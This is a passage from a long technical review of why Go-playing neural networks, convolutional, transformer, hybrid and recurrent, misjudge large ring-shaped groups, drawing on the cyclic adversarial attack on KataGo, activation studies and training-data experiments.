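He then compared three kinds of position. In one, a ring encloses an enemy group, and KataGo misjudges the position. In the other two, the same kind of group is still enclosed, but the stones around it no longer form a connected loop, and KataGo judges these positions correctly. He broke the ring with a crosscut, a 2×2 square in which each colour holds one diagonal. Neither colour connects through a crosscut, so it can open a black ring without letting the white stones inside join those outside. The results did not depend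 on whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or were shared with the enclosed group.

Wu did not publish the number of positions he tried or the evaluations. Wang and colleagues made a similar but more formal comparison, using pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two. In one artificial pair with few available moves, swapping the colours of the marked stones closes or opens the ring. The score, the liberty counts, the fate of every group and the best next moves stay the same, but many KataGo networks evaluate the two boards very differently. The result is the same for a pair from a game that one of the researchers played against KataGo. Changing one stone's colour in that pair alters the score by at most one point.

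Since the liberties stay constant, the change in evaluation must come from another difference between the two boards, and the loop is the obvious candidate. But a network could make the same error without counting anything. Many of the rings that arise in training are alive, so it could have learned that closed rings are safe. Cutting the ring would remove the error in that case too.

Varying the number of eyes and liberties on a ring could distinguish these two possibilities. A rule that adds up counts should rate a ring with no eyes lower than a ring with one, because a count of zero stays zero however many times it is passed around the ring. A rule that treats rings as safe should rate both equally high. The pairs that Wang and colleagues published keep the liberties constant, so they cannot distinguish the two rules.

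A group with one stone missing from the loop can also cause trouble. The team's expert found that the victim sometimes had such a group in games that the adversary lost, and he thought the network probably still treated it as a ring. The victim misjudged a position of this kind in the game that he annotated move by move. Read strictly, the hypothesis implies that the gap should stop the count. But players often treat two stones as connected if the opponent cannot separate them, and a network that does the same could carry counts across the gap.

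KataGo's mistakes on large groups do not all involve rings. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was regularly beating the searchless victim by leading it to build a large group, usually not a ring, with few liberties. The adversary surrounded the group with single stones that the victim could capture on its next move. This method had almost no success against a victim with 4,096 visits, and the adversary later switched mainly to rings. KataGo therefore has a more general weakness with large groups, and rings seem to be the hardest case for search to correct.

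Other programs make the same mistake. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent copy of AlphaZero's method) by hand and found that all three badly misjudged rings. He had tested the first two a couple of years before the cyclic attack, so he did not form the hypothesis only to explain the adversary's games. Leela Zero receives no liberty counts as input, which suggests that KataGo's liberty channels neither cause nor prevent the fault. But all of these networks are convolutional and learned from self-play, and Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

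### The difference at layer 26

Wang and colleagues also recorded the network's activations, the numbers that its channels hold for a given position, and compared them in two ways, both without search. One comparison used a single network on a ring and on the same position with the ring broken. The other used a single ring position and compared the original victim with a later version whose training had included ring positions.

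They examined nine versions of KataGo's 40-block network, including the victim, four older versions and four newer ones. Only the two newest had trained on rings. In a ring position from a real game, all the versions had similar activations up to about layer 11. After that the newest version gradually diverged, most clearly from layers 21 and 22 onward. The networks without ring training differed much less from the victim over a comparable amount of training, so ordinary training drift does not fully explain the gap.

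At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels stood out, especially two that the researchers label M4 and K15. Training on rings changed these channels, and so did breaking the ring. The same channels stood out in three different pairs of positions:

| Position | Is the ring safe? | Change between the two boards | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial board | No | Ring closed or broken | Strong |
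| Game between a researcher and KataGo | No | Ring closed or broken | Strong |
| Based on an adversary's game | Yes | Ring closed, or one stone short of closed | Visible but weaker |
| Control, from the same adversary's game | Already broken on both boards | One stone in a different place | No unusual difference |

The control makes it unlikely that the channels react to just any small change on the board. Wang and colleagues suggest that the signal is weaker for the safe ring because that group is alive whether or not the network misreads the loop.

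In the main text of their paper, the researchers present layer 26 as the point where the two kinds of position clearly separate. But the overall differences grow before that layer, and in Appendix K the researchers write that these channels "may not be the root cause of the problem". Something in the preceding layers probably produces the error, and M4 and K15 may only carry the result.

The channels' activity supports this reading. M4 and K15 change across the whole board, and their sign depends on whose turn it is. A liberty count should instead be stored at the stones of the ring, where the counting rule needs it. The channels look more like an overall evaluation, such as which side is ahead. KataGo's global pooling can spread such an evaluation to every point in one step.

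The depth at which the differences appear is also inconclusive. The researchers' layer labels run from 2 to 41 for the network's 40 blocks, so layer 26 is the 25th block. Information has passed through about 40 of the network's 80 layers by the block labelled 21, and about 50 by the block labelled 26. Either depth is enough for a message to go once round a ring of 40 stones, so the timing is compatible with a count that has started to repeat, but also with any other judgement that takes many layers to form. If counts do go round, the difference should appear later on longer rings, and testing this would require only a set of rings of different lengths.

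### Looking for the count inside a network

Researchers have used several methods to study what Go networks compute, but mapping which stones matter does not by itself explain how a network combines them. *Explaining AlphaGo* (2019), an early example, trains small student networks to imitate ELF OpenGo's value network and uses them to map how nearby stones jointly contribute to its estimate. Each student receives only a 10×10 or 13×13 section of the board. A ring larger than that section would appear as an open chain, so the method would remove the closed loop that makes counting liberties fail.

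*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) applies linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations, to two policy networks with different designs and training. The concepts, such as eyes and cuts, come from human comments on games. A successful probe shows that a network's channels contain information about eyes, but not how the layers worked out the number of eyes or whether they counted one twice.

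*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) studies KataGo's value network. It hides different combinations of stones and looks for sets whose effect on the estimate depends on all the stones being present, or on any one of them being present. Most of the effects it extracted involve many stones. This is expected of a network that judges whole groups, but such effects would appear whether its liberty count was correct or faulty.

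Haoxing Du's work on Leela Zero's policy network came closer to finding the mechanism behind a specific judgement, but it concerned ladders rather than rings. When asked about liberty counting in the discussion of Wu's comment, she replied that she had not looked into the cyclic attack. She added that a group of trainee researchers had studied a related problem but "didn't get very far". She thought a rough explanation of the attack was probably not hard to find, but no one appears to have published one since. No published work has identified channels that count liberties or eyes along a group.

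Finding such a circuit would take two steps. First, a researcher would look for channels whose values grow along an open chain as it gains eyes or liberties, and check whether they keep growing on a ring after reaching the true total. Second, the researcher would test whether those channels cause the error by copying their values from the broken ring into the network's calculation for the closed one. If the estimate for the doomed closed ring then fell to its correct level, the count would be part of the cause. If it stayed high, the mistake would come from somewhere else in the network, even if the channels did overcount.

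## The same attack on a network built from attention

If convolution were the reason that Go networks misjudge rings, a strong network without it should judge them better. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training such a network. They kept KataGo's inputs, output layers, search and self-play, but replaced its convolutional blocks with a vision transformer, which uses attention instead. They then attacked the new network with the same method used against KataGo.

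### Building and training the transformer

The transformer divides the board into patches of 2×2 points. Because 19 is odd, the program adds a row and a column of zeros, which makes 100 patches. Each point has KataGo's 22 yes-or-no inputs, including the liberty counts described earlier, and 19 numbers about the game as a whole, such as the rules in use. A patch therefore holds 4 × 41 = 164 numbers, which the network converts into 384 channels. After 16 layers of attention, the network converts each patch back into separate channels for each point, and KataGo's output layers use these to compute the policy and the value. The network has about 29 million weights, while the KataGo network that lost to the first cyclic attack has about 47 million.

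The team chose the design by training 21 combinations of patch size, width, depth and similar settings on KataGo's existing games and picking the one that learned fastest. The final network learned only from games that transformers played against themselves, because a network trained on games from KataGo, a convolutional program, might copy its mistakes. KataGo also starts 14% of its self-play games from chosen positions that rarely come up in ordinary play. The transformer's training did not include this part, which the team had no access to.

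Training began with a small transformer and moved to a larger one whenever progress slowed. Each larger network first trained on the smaller networks' games and then played its own. The table gives the computing time in days on one V100 chip (GPU-days) and the gain in strength, in Elo points, at 256 visits a move. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of games.

| Transformer | Weights | GPU-days on earlier games | GPU-days of self-play | Elo gained from earlier games | Elo gained from self-play |
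|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 8.0 million | none | 64 | none | baseline |
| 8 layers | 15.1 million | 2 | 301 | 175 | 264 |
| 16 layers | 29.2 million | 22 | 172 | 286 | 18 |

The whole run took 1,247 GPU-days because the team mistakenly used a slow number format. Without that mistake, it would have taken an estimated 563 GPU-days, or about 2.6% of the computing that went into the KataGo victim.

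### Near the top human level, with a great deal of search

The team estimated the transformer's strength by playing it against several KataGo networks. With 32,768 visits per move, it rated 1,125 Elo points above the KataGo victim playing without search. Wang and colleagues had rated the victim without search at 2,738 on the scale of goratings.org, a site that ranks professional players, so the transformer's estimated rating is 3,863. That is just below 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached there. With 65,536 visits, the estimate rises to 3,974.

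An estimate that spans more than a thousand points could easily be wrong, so the team also arranged games against people. A version with 65,536 visits played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server and reached ninth place, ahead of several KataGo bots. It also won two of three games against professionals, beating Yilun Yang (7 dan) once and splitting two games with Ryan Li (4 dan).

According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, Li opened the game that the transformer lost with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner sequence. The transformer played it badly, and Li had a considerable advantage by move 61. Early versions of KataGo also had trouble with this sequence, until its developers added positions from it to its training. Li agreed to avoid it in the rematch, which the transformer won by four points.

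The transformer relies on search far more than KataGo does. A KataGo network from late 2023 needs 64 visits to reach an estimated rating of 3,951, about what the transformer reaches with a thousand times as many. Comparing the two at equal playing strength therefore means giving the transformer, the weaker network, much more search.

### The control network

Besides changing the architecture, the team used a much shorter training run than KataGo's, with a single set of rules and without the chosen starting positions. Any of these training differences could have made the network more or less vulnerable to rings, so as a control they trained a convolutional network with the same settings.

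The control has 10 blocks, 128 channels and 3 million weights, and took 121 GPU-days to train. It learned faster than the 4-layer transformer and ended slightly stronger than the 8-layer one, which has five times as many weights. Tseng and colleagues concluded that vision transformers seem less suited to Go than convolutional networks. The control is weaker and far smaller than the 16-layer transformer, so the fairest comparison uses versions of the two saved during training that are equally strong.

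### The attack works

The team first tried the original adversary, which had been trained to beat KataGo and had never played against a transformer. It won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. This is close to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and like them it is surprising because the adversary loses to amateurs. The sample games on the project's website include losses by 261.5 to 337.5 points, on a board with 361 points, and wins by 86.5 to 130.5.

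Next they continued training the original adversary against the transformer, which started at one visit per move. Each time the adversary won often enough, they doubled the transformer's search, up to 2,048 visits. This took an estimated 409 GPU-days, again corrected for the slow number format. The adversary then won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the maximum it had faced in training.

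The attack's extra training took about 73% as much computing as training the transformer, whereas the original adversary's entire training took about 10% as much as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues give 14% because they use a lower estimate of the computing used to train KataGo. Including the original adversary's training, the attack took more than four times as much computing as the transformer. Much of the difference arises because the transformer was trained with so little computing, so these percentages don't show that it was harder to attack.

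In one example game from the website, the new adversary claimed the centre at move 17 and finished its inner group by move 49. The transformer surrounded that group, closing the ring at move 248, while the adversary surrounded the ring from outside. At move 255 the transformer captured the inner group, which would normally rescue a ring because the captured stones leave room for eyes. But the adversary played back into the space and built a second inner group. The ring was lost by move 283, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

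Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits without computer help. He built a loosely surrounded square group by move 56, then slowly surrounded the ring that formed around it. He gave his outer groups plenty of liberties, so that the transformer could save its ring only by recognising the danger early. He started filling the ring's liberties at about move 176, and the ring was lost by move 208. He found this attack easier than his attacks on KataGo networks trained on ring positions.

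### Whether it is the same weakness

The new adversary's games look different from the original's. It tends to build a small group inside the ring, and the board gets very crowded. In *Beyond the Board*, the team's online post about these results, the writer Gwern Branwen wrote that he had apparently been wrong to suggest earlier that convolution might be inherently vulnerable. But he thought the attack on the transformer looked different enough that the original attack might still be convolutional "in some sense".

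David Wu replied that the particular variant doesn't mean much. Ring fights differ in the size of the ring, the size and kind of its eyes, whether the inner group is alive, whether the ring is racing an outside group, and much else. An adversary that finds one working variant has little reason to look for others, so which one it settles on is partly chance.

The results support Wu. The original adversary sometimes beat the transformer with its original attack, and Pelrine's inner group followed a shape from some of those wins. The attack also transfers in the other direction. The adversary that trained against the transformer beats the convolutional control easily, so it cannot depend on a peculiarity of attention. (The control is the weaker player, so this doesn't show which design is more vulnerable.)

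The team's direct test on a position is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how well an adversary lures its opponent. They built a ring by hand on an 11×11 board, in a position where Black is winning. In ten trials at 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. KataGo networks show the same contrast when researchers cut a ring. More search corrected the error on this small board, lowering the estimate with the ring intact to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

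The team deliberately constructed this single position. It proves that the transformer can misjudge a ring that lies entirely within its receptive field, but not how often this happens.

### Vulnerability during training

The team also played both adversaries against versions of the transformer and the control saved during training. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and lost to the adversaries more often as they became stronger.

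Each time the team moved to a larger transformer, vulnerability dropped because the new network started with random weights. It rose again quickly as the new network learned from the smaller networks' games. A network with random weights plays terrible Go, yet the adversary won less often against it than against a strong one. The attack may need a competent opponent, since a beginner may not surround the group in the middle, and without that ring the adversary has nothing to capture.

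The curves therefore reflect both a network's readiness to build rings and its failure to defend them. A network could become more vulnerable late in training without judging rings any worse. Testing each saved version on the 11×11 position would separate the two effects, but the team reports that test only for the finished transformer.

The 4-layer, 8-layer and 16-layer transformers were all vulnerable by the end of their training, so making the network four times as deep did not remove the weakness. But these were stages of one run, in which strength and training data changed along with depth. The 8-layer network trained first on games played by the 4-layer network, in which there was hardly ever a reason to punish a ring, and the 16-layer network trained on games from both. Separate runs from scratch at each depth would be a fairer test of whether depth helps.

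The 4-layer result also bears on Wu's hypothesis that liberty counts circulate around a ring. If a 4-layer transformer passed information only between adjacent patches, a count could travel just four patches, or about eight points, which is too short to circle any large ring. Either attention carries information farther in each layer, or the network loses to the same attack for some reason other than repeated counting.

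The comparison with the control slightly favours the transformer. The control began losing to the original adversary at a lower playing strength, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that transformers may be "marginally more robust" at a given strength. The gap could also arise because the original adversary trained only against convolutional KataGo networks and learned to predict their moves. The control is a small network of that kind, so it may play the moves the adversary predicts more often than the transformer does.

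### What the experiment rules out

Tseng and colleagues write that they "disprove" the hypothesis that the inductive biases of convolutional networks cause the cyclic vulnerability. Later in the paper they are more careful, and do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would solve the problem.

The experiment refutes the claim that a Go network must use convolution to have this weakness. The transformer is a good counterexample because it learned from its own games, lost to both an adversary and a human, and failed on a hand-built position. The result also counts against explanations that depend only on a network's limited reach, since a patch on one side of the board can draw on a patch on the other side in the transformer's first layer.

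Architecture may still play a part. Convolutional networks and transformers could each be biased towards learning some simple rule for judging groups, and both rules could fail on rings. Ye and colleagues found a similar problem in their graph experiments, where small transformers with no convolution learned a faulty shortcut. Convolution could also make the weakness worse without being necessary for it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* offers some evidence for this, reporting smaller errors on rings from a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers.

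The experiment weakens the expressive limit most of the three explanations. If the problem were that convolution cannot compute the right answer, a network without that limit should have done better. The result is roughly what data scarcity predicted. A learning bias was compatible with either outcome, and it still fits the result if both designs share the bias.

The two networks also share KataGo's inputs and output layers, so a fault in either would affect both. Such a fault is a less likely explanation because Leela Zero, which lacks KataGo's liberty inputs, also misjudges rings.

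### Was the transformer deep enough?

Tseng and colleagues consider whether the transformer's 16 layers are too few for the whole-board analysis that a ring requires, and conclude that a marginal increase in depth would not help. If the transformer lacked depth, they argue, it should at least do better than convolutional networks on small boards, where there is less to analyse. But its adversary beats it at 512 visits on boards as small as 13×13, much as the original adversary beat KataGo on boards down to 12×12.

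The numbers for the 11×11 position support them. Even a ring along the edge of that board has only 40 stones, so no two of its stones are more than 20 steps apart along it. Ye and colleagues calculate that attention can cover 27 steps in three layers. Passing information only between adjacent patches would take ten layers to cover 20 steps. The network's sixteen layers should be enough either way, although it also needs them to judge everything else on the board.

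But a lack of depth could do harm indirectly. The same weights have to work on every board size, and more than half of the transformer's training games were on the full 19×19 board. If 16 layers were too few for the hardest groups there, the network might have learned a rough rule and applied it on small boards too. Overlong paths had the same effect in the graph experiments. The small-board results make a simple lack of depth an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out this indirect effect.

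Width may be more of a problem than depth. The idealised method of following a group with attention needs a list of the group's stones, which in its simplest form takes 361 channels, one for each point on the board. The transformer's 384 channels can hold one such list per patch, but a 2×2 patch can touch four different groups, as in a crosscut, and four lists would take 1,444 channels. A network can learn more compact codes, but with coarse patches it has to keep more groups separate within each patch.

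Finer patches might therefore help. In short trials, the team tried patches from a single point up to the whole board, but chose among them by learning speed, not by accuracy on rings. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) describes a chess transformer that treats every square as a separate unit and whose position encoding and outputs follow the layout of the board. It added over 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess program. This gain in general playing strength shows that a transformer designed for its game can play much better than a generic one, but not that it would judge rings correctly.

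The team estimates that more self-play would have added about 100 Elo points to its transformer at 256 visits. A separate 16-layer transformer, trained on games played by KataGo's stronger convolutional networks, was 277 Elo points stronger than the self-taught one at 300 visits. Better weights for this architecture clearly exist, and nobody knows how the best of them would evaluate rings. The experiment measured the result of one modest self-play run, which is weaker evidence about what a transformer can represent.

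Transformers for Go have improved a great deal since. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announces that the Go analysis service has switched to KataGo's new transformer network, and reports stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreads in complicated fights. The 2024 network's poor strength for the compute it used was therefore not inherent to attention. The notice gives no results for rings, and even a good result would not show whether the architecture or the data was responsible, because KataGo's main training run has included ring positions since December 2022.

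### Self-play as the alternative cause

If convolution is not the common cause, the cause should be something else that the vulnerable programs share. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a network meets only one opponent, with the same strength and the same way of evaluating positions. This may discourage exploration, so the network settles into a stable way of playing and keeps a method of judging groups that fails badly on rings. They also allow that the weakness may come from deep learning in general.

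Wu gives a similar account in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* but puts more weight on the data. Large groups can fight in an enormous number of ways, and self-play explores the ordinary ones reasonably well. But rings are rare, and what a network learns about ordinary groups does not carry over to them well enough. This leaves many separate flaws, some in positions that people find simple.

Architecture could also matter under Wu's account. Self-play explains why a network sees few large rings, but not why it needs so many examples of them. Amateurs also see few, yet they count liberties on a ring as they would on any other group. Whether a network can extend what it has learned in this way depends on its design as well as its data.

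The Flying Dagger game is a small piece of evidence that training data matters. Early KataGo and the transformer both misplayed the sequence despite their different architectures, and KataGo improved after its developers added positions from the sequence to its training data. The comparison with rings is imperfect because the Flying Dagger is a specific sequence that a network can largely memorise, while rings come in countless forms.

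The transformer and the control both learned by self-play, so the experiment did not test its effect. Self-play is suspected mainly because it remains a possible cause after the team excluded convolution. Tseng and colleagues suggest training methods that might avoid the problem. One is PSRO, which keeps a growing collection of players and trains each new one to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. If one of those players specialised in capturing rings, the others would have to learn to defend them. Another method, used for the Stratego program DeepNash, is designed to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. They did not try either method on Go.

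## Hybrid and recurrent networks

The pure transformer has no convolution, and it still lost to the cyclic attack. Hybrid networks combine convolution with attention. A team at Academia Sinica in Taiwan built one called ResTNet and tested it on rings in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*.

### The order of the blocks

ResTNet stacks residual blocks (R), which have two convolutional layers each, and transformer blocks (T), which use attention. It represents each point separately, whereas the pure transformer uses 2×2 patches, which can combine several groups in one patch. Each point keeps its own channels between the two kinds of block.

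To find a good order, the team trained eleven networks of six blocks on the 9×9 board. Each learned from a million self-play games, which took about 200 hours on a 1080 Ti, an older Nvidia gaming chip. It then played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks with two seconds per move. Eight of the eleven did as follows:

| Order of blocks | Time per evaluation (milliseconds) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
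| RRRRRR (convolution only) | 3.1 | 54.6% |
| RRRRRT | 3.7 | 56.0% |
| RRRRTT | 4.2 | 51.8% |
| TRRRRT | 4.6 | 43.9% |
| RTRRRT | 4.6 | 54.4% |
| RRTRRT | 4.6 | 60.8% |
| RRRTRT | 4.6 | 49.1% |
| TTTTTT (attention only) | 8.1 | 39.9% |

The other three networks ended with three, four and five consecutive transformer blocks, and won 47.9%, 37.4% and 31.2% of their games, respectively. The team concludes that a Go network should extract local patterns before it processes the whole board, and then alternate between the two.

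The best hybrid won even though it was about 50% slower than the convolutional network and so searched fewer positions in its two seconds. The attention-only network was slower still, so reduced search explains part of its poor result. The exact ranking is less certain. Moving one transformer block one place, from RRTRRT to RRRTRT, lowered the result by almost 12 percentage points. The team's error margins of about two points account for chance in the evaluation games, but not for differences that can arise between training runs of the same design.

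For the full 19×19 board, the team compared a network of ten residual blocks with a hybrid in the order RRRTRRTRRT. Training from self-play would have taken too much compute, so both networks learned from a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server. The hybrid won 60.9% of its games against four small KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. In Hex, where a player wins by joining two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones, the networks learned by self-play. The hybrid won 58.0% of its games against the program MoHex, compared with 50.4% for the convolutional network.

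### ResTNet on recorded rings

The ring test uses 24 games from the website *Adversarial policies in Go* in which the cyclic adversary drew the patched KataGo into building a ring. The team ran two experiments on these games with the 19×19 networks.

In one experiment, the networks had to judge who would own the stones near the end of each game. The team added an output that gives every point a number from −1 (White will own it) to 1 (Black will own it). The mean square error is the average of

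(predicted owner − true owner)²

over the points that count. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 4 for a completely confident wrong one. A network that gave 0 everywhere, meaning "no idea", would have an error of exactly 1. In one game the convolutional network's error was 3.95, which is possible only if the average covers little besides the misjudged stones.

In the other experiment, each network played on from 24 positions, one from each game, that already contained a ring. It played every position 30 times against the adversary, for a total of 720 games. Unless it detected the threat and found the right moves, it lost the ring and the game. The attack probability is the share of games in which the adversary succeeded.

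| | Convolution only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean square error | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games with an error above 3 | 12 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Games with an error below 1 | 4 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Attack probability | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Highest attack probability from one position | 96.67% | 50% |

The hybrid's average error is still no better than that of an uninformed prediction, but it was rarely confidently wrong, whereas the convolutional network was confidently wrong in half of the games. The hybrid also lost less often from each of the 24 positions. This consistency matters more than the total of 720 games, since 30 games from one position provide little evidence about other rings.

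The two measures do not always agree. In three games the convolutional network's error was below 0.01, yet it lost 67% to 93% of the games it played from the positions with the same numbers. Evidently, a network may judge a ring correctly near the end of a game but not detect the danger early enough to save the ring.

Both networks learned from the same human games, so a shortage of rings in the data cannot by itself explain why the hybrid judged the positions better. This is good evidence that architecture affects how well a network handles rings. The result also weakens the case for blaming self-play, because the convolutional network never trained on self-play games and still lost from most of the positions. Strong human players seldom build large doomed rings either, so scarce data remains a possible cause of the convolutional network's failure.

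The size of the networks may explain part of the gap. Ten residual blocks contain 20 convolutional layers, enough for 20 rounds of flood fill, but a ring of 60 stones needs 30. Attention could cover that distance in a few layers. The KataGo network that lost to the cyclic attack already has enough convolutional layers, 80, so adding attention might help it much less.

The team also mapped which points the attention layers draw on. For one point, the attention fell only on white stones that survived to the end of the game, even though these stones were spread across the board. This fits the idea that attention helps the network judge distant groups. But the team picked this example from many attention maps, and a map cannot show that the network used the information correctly.

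### Why recorded games are weak evidence

The 24 games are positions selected from those a convolutional network got wrong. Another convolutional network is likely to get many of them wrong too, but a hybrid may make its mistakes on rings the test does not include.

The adversary had also trained only against KataGo and had no chance to adapt. This matters because the pure transformer looked nearly immune to the original adversary but lost most of its games to a retrained one. The ResTNet games start with the ring in place, so the adversary doesn't have to lure its opponent into that position, but they test only the kinds of ring that one adversary tended to set up.

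An adversary retrained against the hybrid would search for whatever rings it misjudges. If the adversary needed much more training than the one against the convolutional network, or could not win at all, the case for attention would be much stronger. The team did not run this experiment. The team expects that self-play training could lower the attack probability further, but this is doubtful because self-play has produced the weakness in every program that researchers have attacked this way.

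### KataGo's transformers

ResTNet is a small network, but KataGo has since adopted attention at full scale. The first official release to support transformers, version 1.17.0, came out on 29 July 2026. KataGo's developers call the new networks stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On 25 August they uploaded the first transformers to the main training run and said self-play would soon switch to them. Three weeks later they wrote that training was going well, but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems they were trying to fix.

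The ratings on the project's site support the claim about strength. In July 2026 the strongest network with a reliable rating was a convolutional one with 40 nested blocks, and a transformer has since replaced it. The developers compute these ratings from more than two million games at equal visits, which favours slower networks. They suggest that each doubling of speed may be worth 150 to 250 Elo points, so a comparison at equal time could give different results.

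A weakness that all the networks share cannot show up in the ratings, because KataGo networks play only each other in these games. The developers warn that the ratings might be slightly inflated for this reason.

No one appears to have published a test of KataGo's transformers on rings, either on recorded positions or against a retrained adversary. A bad result would be as hard to interpret as a good one, because most of the training games come from convolutional networks. The run had collected 95 million of its current 106 million games by early July, before transformers joined its self-play. A transformer that learned from these games could pick up the convolutional networks' misjudgements even if its design were better suited to rings.

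### Repeating one layer

ResTNet and KataGo's transformers have a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. A recurrent network applies the same layer, or the same short block of layers, again and again:

h(t + 1) = F(h(t), x)

Here x is the board, h(t) holds the channels after t rounds, and F is the repeated block, which uses the same weights in every round. After the last round, another layer turns the channels into an answer.

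Flood fill repeats the same step each round, as a recurrent network does, and a longer group only needs more rounds. An ordinary network must learn the weights for this step separately in each layer, so if the training games contain only short rings, the later layers are not trained to perform it. A recurrent network uses the same weights in every round, so short rings train the weights that long rings need, and the network can run for more rounds on the longer ones.

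A network with shared weights can still learn the wrong rule. The adding rule in Wu's hypothesis also repeats one step, but its count on a ring never settles, which makes the fault easier to train away. If the network is trained to give the same answer after 24 rounds as after 80, the adding rule fails on a ring, while flood fill passes because its marks stop changing once they cover the whole group. The training games must still include some rings.

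### What networks learn from mazes

Mazes test a similar skill, because two squares can be close together on the page but far apart along the path. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent convolutional networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 mazes. The networks solved more of the larger mazes when they ran for more iterations than in training.

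However, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) found in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* that too many rounds ruined the answers, a fault they call overthinking. A liberty count that grows with every lap of a ring would be an example. To fix this, they gave the network the original maze again in every round, just as flood fill needs the positions of the stones in every round. They also varied the number of rounds during training, so that the network could not learn steps that work only at a particular round. After training on 9×9 mazes, the improved network solved the great majority of 59×59 mazes, which have about 43 times as many squares.

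*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) reports that networks which handled larger mazes failed when the mazes changed in other ways. One such change was adding loops, which the training mazes did not have. This is discouraging for Go, because a ring is a loop in a group of stones. A recurrent network trained only on groups without loops could handle very long chains and still fail on rings.

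Two small models from 2025 repeat transformer layers instead of convolutional ones. Both trained on 1,000 mazes of 30×30 squares and were tested on new mazes of the same size. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, from Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million weights and solved 74.5% of them. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from *Less is More*, repeats a network of only two layers with 7 million weights and solved 85.3%. A version of the Tiny Recursive Model without attention did better at Sudoku but solved none of the mazes, so repetition alone was not enough. These results show that a very small network can learn to follow long paths from few examples, but not that it can handle paths longer than those it trained on.

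A Go network would also have less help in learning the method. The maze networks trained on the correct path, square by square. KataGo trains on who won the game, which moves its search preferred and who owned each point at the end, none of which directly shows which stones are connected.

No strong Go program appears to use a recurrent network of this kind. One obstacle is speed, because the program evaluates thousands of positions per move, and 30 extra rounds for a ring of 60 stones would slow each evaluation. The KataGo developers estimate that a network that takes twice as long must be 150 to 250 Elo points stronger at equal visits to play as well in the same time. A faster design could use an ordinary network for most of the computation and add one narrow recurrent block that only tracks connections. Training it on short rings and testing it on longer ones would show whether it had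 learned to follow a group or had only memorised the shapes in its training games.

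## Rare positions and training on the attack

KataGo's developers tried changing some of the games their network learned from, which was simpler than designing a new kind of network. If networks misjudge rings only because rings are rare, training on more of them should fix the problem, and the adversary's games were a ready source of examples.

### How rare dangerous rings are

Wu based his estimate that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games on experience and inference, and no one appears to have published a count. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he says that a notable case comes up among top professionals only every few years and usually makes the Go news. He also points out that KataGo's evaluations of many rings changed dramatically within two months of starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from ring positions. If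 rings had already been that common, a few more would have made little difference.

Even if such rings are rare in self-play, the number of games containing one may not be tiny. The network that first lost to the cyclic attack was trained on about 57 million games, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 57,000 games with a ring. The true number is probably much lower. KataGo's self-play games are public, so an ordinary program that traces groups could count the games with rings.

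Professional games contain too few rings to train on, as Wu says in the post that luigi quotes, but the adversary made it easy to generate many varied examples. luigi also passes on a suggestion to train KataGo on toroidal Go, where the board wraps around at the edges and rings are more common. No one appears to have tried it.

### A rare opening that KataGo learned

KataGo had already overcome one blind spot, in the Flying Dagger sequence that the transformer misplayed against Ryan Li, with the help of chosen positions. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, Wu, posting as lightvector, suggests that the sequence may be even more complex than the taisha and the avalanche, two older sequences known for their difficulty. He writes that some of its lines are very hard or outright blind spots for Go programs "if trained without aid".

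Both sides in self-play misjudge such a sequence in the same way, so the games seldom contain the correct continuation. When KataGo's developers started some self-play games from positions inside the sequence, the network learned from the results. The architecture stayed the same, so the earlier mistakes came from the training games rather than a limit on what the network could compute.

The developers hoped the same method would work for rings, although rings come in far more forms than a single opening.

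### Errors follow frequency

A network could in principle learn a general rule from common positions and apply it to rare ones. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested how rarity affects AlphaZero-style programs in four games much smaller than Go. They ranked the positions in the programs' games from most to least common. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the position at rank n followed

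S(n) ∝ 1 / nᵅ

with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. If α is 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. This pattern is called Zipf's law, after a linguist who described it in word counts.

They compared their results with a theory of language models in which a network learns separate skills in order of frequency, and each skill uses the same number of weights, c. A network with N weights then learns the N/c most common skills. If α is 1, a skill ten times rarer ranks ten times lower, so learning it takes a network ten times larger. On this theory, making a skill ten times more common in training would help about as much as making the network ten times larger, which is the hoped-for benefit of adding rings.

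The measurements partly fit the theory. For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros used an exact solver to find the true result z of each position and compared it with the network's estimate v. The error, (z − v)², rose steadily as positions became rarer, and larger networks made smaller errors. The theory predicts a sharp jump in error between learned and unlearned skills instead of a gradual rise, but board positions are not independent skills.

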